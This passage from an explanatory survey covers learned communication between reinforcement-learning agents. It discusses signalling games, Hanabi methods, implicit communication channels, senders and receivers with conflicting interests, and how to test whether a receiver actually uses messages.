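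In the first test, which had a single step, the sender saw a handwritten digit and sent one of 20 messages, and the receiver saw another digit and had to name the sum of the two. In the second, one agent could easily find treasure at the bottom of a tunnel but not reach it, while the other could reach it but had to search. Eccles and colleagues ran each version 50 times and counted the runs that earned clearly more than agents could without communicating.

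| Additional objective | Successful runs, digits | Successful runs, treasure | Average reward, treasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.5 |
| Receiver's | 88% | 64% | 13.9 |
| Sender's | 98% | 84% | 14.2 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.1 |

In the digit task, the order of events matched the explanation. With the receiver's objective, the sender was the first who could benefit from the channel, and with the sender's objective, the receiver was. But many successful pairs in the treasure task stopped at a poor code, in which the sender reported on only one of the four tunnels.

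Natasha Jaques and colleagues proposed rewarding the sender for influencing the receiver, but no runs with this reward succeeded in the digit task. Eccles and colleagues suggest this is because the messages that most influence a given receiver may be unrelated to what the sender has seen.

### A receiver that knows the sender's current rule

In the four-day example, the caretaker has to discover the robot's code from experience. If it always knew the robot's current rule, it could respond to a new code at once. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) study this second case in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, using the preferences of the booking game. The sender learns, and the receiver always makes the best booking given the sender's current policy, including the sender's random experiments.

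When the players have the same interests, babbling is unstable. Suppose one message becomes slightly more common for 50-minute jobs. The caretaker then books slightly more than half an hour after hearing it, which suits long jobs better and short jobs worse. The robot therefore uses the message more for long jobs and less for short ones, and the caretaker's response grows stronger. Because bookings can change by any amount, even a faint signal affects them, whereas a caretaker choosing between two rooms may not react to it.

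Calvano and colleagues prove a lower bound on the share of the possible gain from communication that the players obtain once learning settles. With 21 states, the bound is 98%. In 1,000 simulated runs that started from babbling, the share was between 98% and 99.5%. No run ended in full revelation, even when the sender started there. Any message might be an experiment by the sender, so the receiver responds cautiously, and the sender learns to exaggerate to compensate.

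Public-belief methods apply the common-information idea to learning, and they give players who share a reward the same advantage. The robot would earn 1 from its first right turn on a kitchen day, instead of losing 2 while the caretaker was still learning what the turn meant.

The card game Hanabi became the standard test for such methods. Players see everyone's cards except their own and together try to play each colour in ascending order, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use up a token to point out all cards of one colour or number in a teammate's hand, but no other talk is allowed. Players therefore also have to signal through their choice of moves. If a player points out one card when several other hints were possible, a teammate can take this as a signal to play that card.

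In 2019, Foerster and colleagues' Bayesian Action Decoder learned to choose prescriptions and used them to update a public belief about the hidden cards after each move. The Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), from the same year, showed teammates during training both the move a player made and the move it would have made if it had not been experimenting, so that random moves did not obscure the meaning of deliberate ones.

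Even a receiver that decodes perfectly does not guarantee a good code, as the reinforcement-learning baseline that Sokota and colleagues compared with MEME showed.

### Learning through implicit channels

A designer can also fix part of the code in advance. In *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) do this with "scouting actions", which mainly gather information and affect the task either not at all or in the same way whichever one the agent picks. Hints in Hanabi are an example, because each uses up one token. Before training, the designer assigns a message to each scouting action. At each step, one learned policy decides whether the agent makes an ordinary move or sends a message, and a second chooses the message. Every agent can decode the message from the scouting action.

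In their first task, three agents each have a digit, shown on a seven-segment display that only the other two can see. On its turn, an agent either guesses its own digit or reveals whether one segment of another agent's digit is lit. The state of the segment conveys at most one bit, but the choice among the 14 possible hints can convey up to 3.8 bits, more than the 3.3 needed to name a digit. The baseline, VDN, trains agents on a shared reward by adding up their separate value estimates, and has no agreed code. Agents learned to guess correctly under all methods, but they took about 12.4 turns per game with the baseline and 8.63 with a code. Three of those turns are guesses, so the code reduced the number of hints from about 9.4 to 5.6.

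In the second task, four agents move around a 5 × 5 grid looking for goals that only their teammates can see. Each agent can either move or reveal a neighbouring cell. Agents that used the choice of cell as a code scored 2.17 times as much as the baselines.

For four-player Hanabi, Wang and colleagues added a trick from puzzles about guessing the colour of one's own hat, which lets the sender inform two teammates with one hint. Suppose messages run from 0 to 7, and the sender wants to tell one teammate "5" and another "6". It adds the numbers, subtracts 8 and broadcasts 3. The first teammate can see the second's cards, so it can work out that the second's message is 6. It then subtracts 6 from 3 and adds 8 to get 5. The second teammate finds its 6 in the same way.

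This version averaged 24.91 points. Wang and colleagues report averages of 23.81 for SAD, 19.13 for a method that models other players' reasoning, and 17 for average human players. A 2020 method that searches during play had already reached 24.96. The 24.91 comes from the best of more than three training runs. People designed the hat code, so the result doesn't show that agents would find such a code by trial and error. The result also depends on actions that are nearly interchangeable for the task, which the robot's two routes are not. Wang and colleagues leave tasks without scouting actions to future work.

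### When the learners want different things

Condorelli and Furlan let two simple learners play the Crawford–Sobel game. Their setup matches the booking game with six states, where the robot's jobs take 0, 12, 24, 36, 48 or 60 minutes, the robot has six messages, and the caretaker can book any multiple of six minutes. They did 1,000 runs at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 30 minutes. In most runs, the learners ended up at or very near an equilibrium.

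The information in the messages fell steadily as the bias grew. Full honesty is an equilibrium when the bias is below 6 minutes, but the learners reached it only when the bias was close to zero. Between 6 and 18 minutes, they reached either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative, and they tended to reach the second when the sender was nearly indifferent between the two. Above 18 minutes, babbling is the only equilibrium.

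Neither learner knew the other's rule, yet they didn't get stuck in babbling. One likely reason is that a message has to move the caretaker's estimate by only three minutes to change the best booking. The learners also experimented for a long time, and they came closer to the best equilibrium when they reduced their experimenting more slowly. When short jobs were more common than long ones, the receiver sometimes did worse than under babbling, even though it could have ignored the messages, and this remains unexplained.

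Calvano and colleagues, by contrast, study a receiver that always knows the current policy. They find that once the bias exceeds half the distance between neighbouring states, no equilibrium is stable and the code keeps changing. In their simulations, the sender uses the same message for the longest jobs and tends to switch each shorter job to the message of a slightly longer one. The message it stops using for the shortest jobs then appears only in random experiments, so the receiver responds to it with a booking of about half an hour. The sender then starts using that message for jobs of about that length, and the cycle continues.

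Both players earned more on average than in the best Crawford–Sobel equilibrium. This is consistent with the limit on equilibrium talk because the players aren't in equilibrium. The sender can always gain by exaggerating a little more, but the receiver adjusts as soon as the sender does. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a receiver that learned more slowly than the sender would get less information, and perhaps none.

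### Markov signalling games

*Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) extends learning between players with different interests to a task with many steps. In its Markov signalling game, the sender sees the state s and the receiver sees only part of it, o. The sender sends a signal σ with probability φ(σ | s, o), and the receiver takes action a with probability π(a | o, σ). The state and the action determine both players' rewards and the next state, so the signal affects these only through the action.

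To improve its signals, the sender follows what Lin and colleagues call the signalling gradient, which is proportional to

E[ W(s, a) × (∇ log π(a | o, σ) + ∇ log φ(σ | s, o)) ]

W(s, a) is the sender's expected future reward after action a in state s, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the sender's parameters. The first term passes the gradient through the signal and the receiver's policy, as in DIAL, but uses the sender's reward. The second is the usual term for a learner that treats its signals as actions.

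A selfish sender that follows this gradient can still teach the receiver to ignore it. Lin and colleagues therefore penalise the sender for breaking obedience constraints. If each signal recommends an action, the constraints are

Σ P(s) φ(a | s) [r(s, a) − r(s, a′)] ≥ 0 for all a and a′

where the sum runs over states, P(s) is the probability of state s and r is the receiver's reward. As in the persuasive schemes of Bernasconi and colleagues, the receiver must never gain by disobeying. Lin and colleagues found exact recommendations too rigid for learners, which can only obey or ignore them. Their extended version allows any set of signals, and requires that the receiver do at least as well by responding to σ as by acting as if it had received some other signal.

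In the test, a professor recommends students to a company. A third of the students are strong. The company gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 from every hire. If the professor recommends all the strong students and a share q of the weak ones, the constraint on recommendations to hire is 1/3 − 2q/3 ≥ 0, so q can be at most 1/2.

| What the learners reached | Methods | Professor's payoff in theory | Company's payoff in theory |
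|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | Selfish senders without constraints | 0 | 0 |
| Honesty | DIAL | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| All strong and half the weak recommended | Selfish senders with constraints | 2/3 | 0 |

DIAL made the professor honest because it passes the company's learning signal back to the professor, who then learns to serve the company. The third outcome is the best rule for a professor who can commit. Lin and colleagues say their method removes the need to assume commitment, but the penalty seems to serve the same purpose as that assumption. Without the penalty, the professor would recommend every weak student and the company would stop acting on the recommendations.

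The signalling gradient made little difference in this one-step problem, but it mattered in a grid task where the sender was rewarded when the receiver reached a red apple, and the receiver was rewarded for reaching a green apple it couldn't see.

### Repeated advice under a commitment

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, keep the commitment and let the sender learn what to commit to. Before each episode, the sender announces a probability p. At each step, it recommends the receiver's best action with probability p and its own favourite otherwise. Let U₀ be what the receiver earns alone, V_R what it earns if all advice serves the receiver, and V_S what it earns if all advice serves the sender. The lowest p at which listening is worthwhile is

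p = (U₀ − V_S) / (V_R − V_S)

or zero if this is negative. For the recommendation letters, it is (0 + 1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3), or 1/2. A professor who is honest half the time and otherwise recommends everyone will recommend half the weak students. In the experiment, which let the professor choose a separate rate for each type of student, simple learners came close to this. They earned averages of 0.54 for the professor and 0.06 for the company.

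The second experiment used a 10 × 10 grid with apples and diamonds. The receiver wanted only apples, and Sreenivas and Larson varied the angle between the two players' interests. At 0° both wanted apples, at 90° the sender wanted only diamonds, and at 180° it lost reward whenever the receiver collected an apple. Average rewards per episode were:

| Angle | Receiver, sees about 10% | Sender | Receiver, sees about 50% | Sender |
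|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| 45° | 33.2 | 49.5 | 46.6 | 32.2 |
| 90° | −6.3 | 47.7 | 35.3 | −3.4 |
| 180° | −6.2 | −35.4 | 31.8 | −74.8 |

When acting alone, the receiver averaged −20.8 with a narrow view and 11.7 with a wider one. At 90°, a receiver with a narrow view therefore did better by following advice meant to serve the sender than by acting alone, and the sender learned to set p to zero. A receiver with a wider view needed the sender less, so it received better advice and could also reject recommendations that looked bad.

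Sreenivas and Larson then let the sender demand a share of the receiver's reward in return for advice. When the two had identical interests and the receiver saw little, the receiver's reward fell from 53.7 to 6.3, the sender's rose from 53.7 to 78.5, and their combined reward fell by about a fifth. Demanding a share didn't always help the sender, whose reward at 90° fell from 47.7 to 34.8.

### Testing whether the receiver uses the signal

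Many studies have taken a correlation between an agent's messages and its observations or actions as a sign of communication. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) showed that this correlation can arise even when the other agent ignores the messages. Two learners exchanged messages and then chose actions in games whose payoffs changed every round and were visible to both. One agent's messages clearly indicated its next action, and when each agent had two actions to choose from, the mutual information between message and action was 0.20.

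The experimenters then replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it, throughout training. The mutual information between the message sent and the sender's action was still 0.20, even though the sender's messages could not influence the other agent. This happened because each agent used the same network layers to choose its action and its message. When those layers learned to distinguish situations that called for different actions, the agent's messages in those situations also came to differ. With separate networks, the mutual information fell to 0.03.

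Lowe and colleagues tested whether the receiver was listening by changing only the message and measuring whether the receiver's action probabilities changed. The message had practically no effect in 89% of the games with two actions and 99.9% of those with eight. A simple correlation between messages and the receiver's actions would not have been a reliable substitute, because the best response to "I will take action 1" may depend on the payoffs. A receiver could then use every message and still show no correlation on average.

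*Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures listening by how well a classifier can predict an agent's actions from the messages it received. This measure can also mislead, because a message can predict an action without influencing it when the sender and receiver see some of the same things. Intervening on the messages avoids this problem. In the treasure task, Eccles and colleagues replaced the sender's messages with a constant signal for one tunnel. In a typical successful pair, the receiver then reached that tunnel after 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when it received the sender's own messages.

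Removing the channel from trained agents is a weaker test, because a network may perform badly on any unfamiliar input, even if the messages were useless. Lowe and colleagues consider it better evidence if agents trained with a channel earn more reward than agents trained without one. But this comparison may not reveal communication either, because agents without a channel may learn to coordinate in some other way and earn just as much.

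Even a receiver that understands a signal perfectly may have no use for it. Calvano and colleagues give an example that carries over to the six-length booking game. If the robot sends one message for jobs of 0 or 60 minutes and another for all others, the message conveys 0.92 bits. The average job is 30 minutes in both cases, so the caretaker makes the same booking either way.
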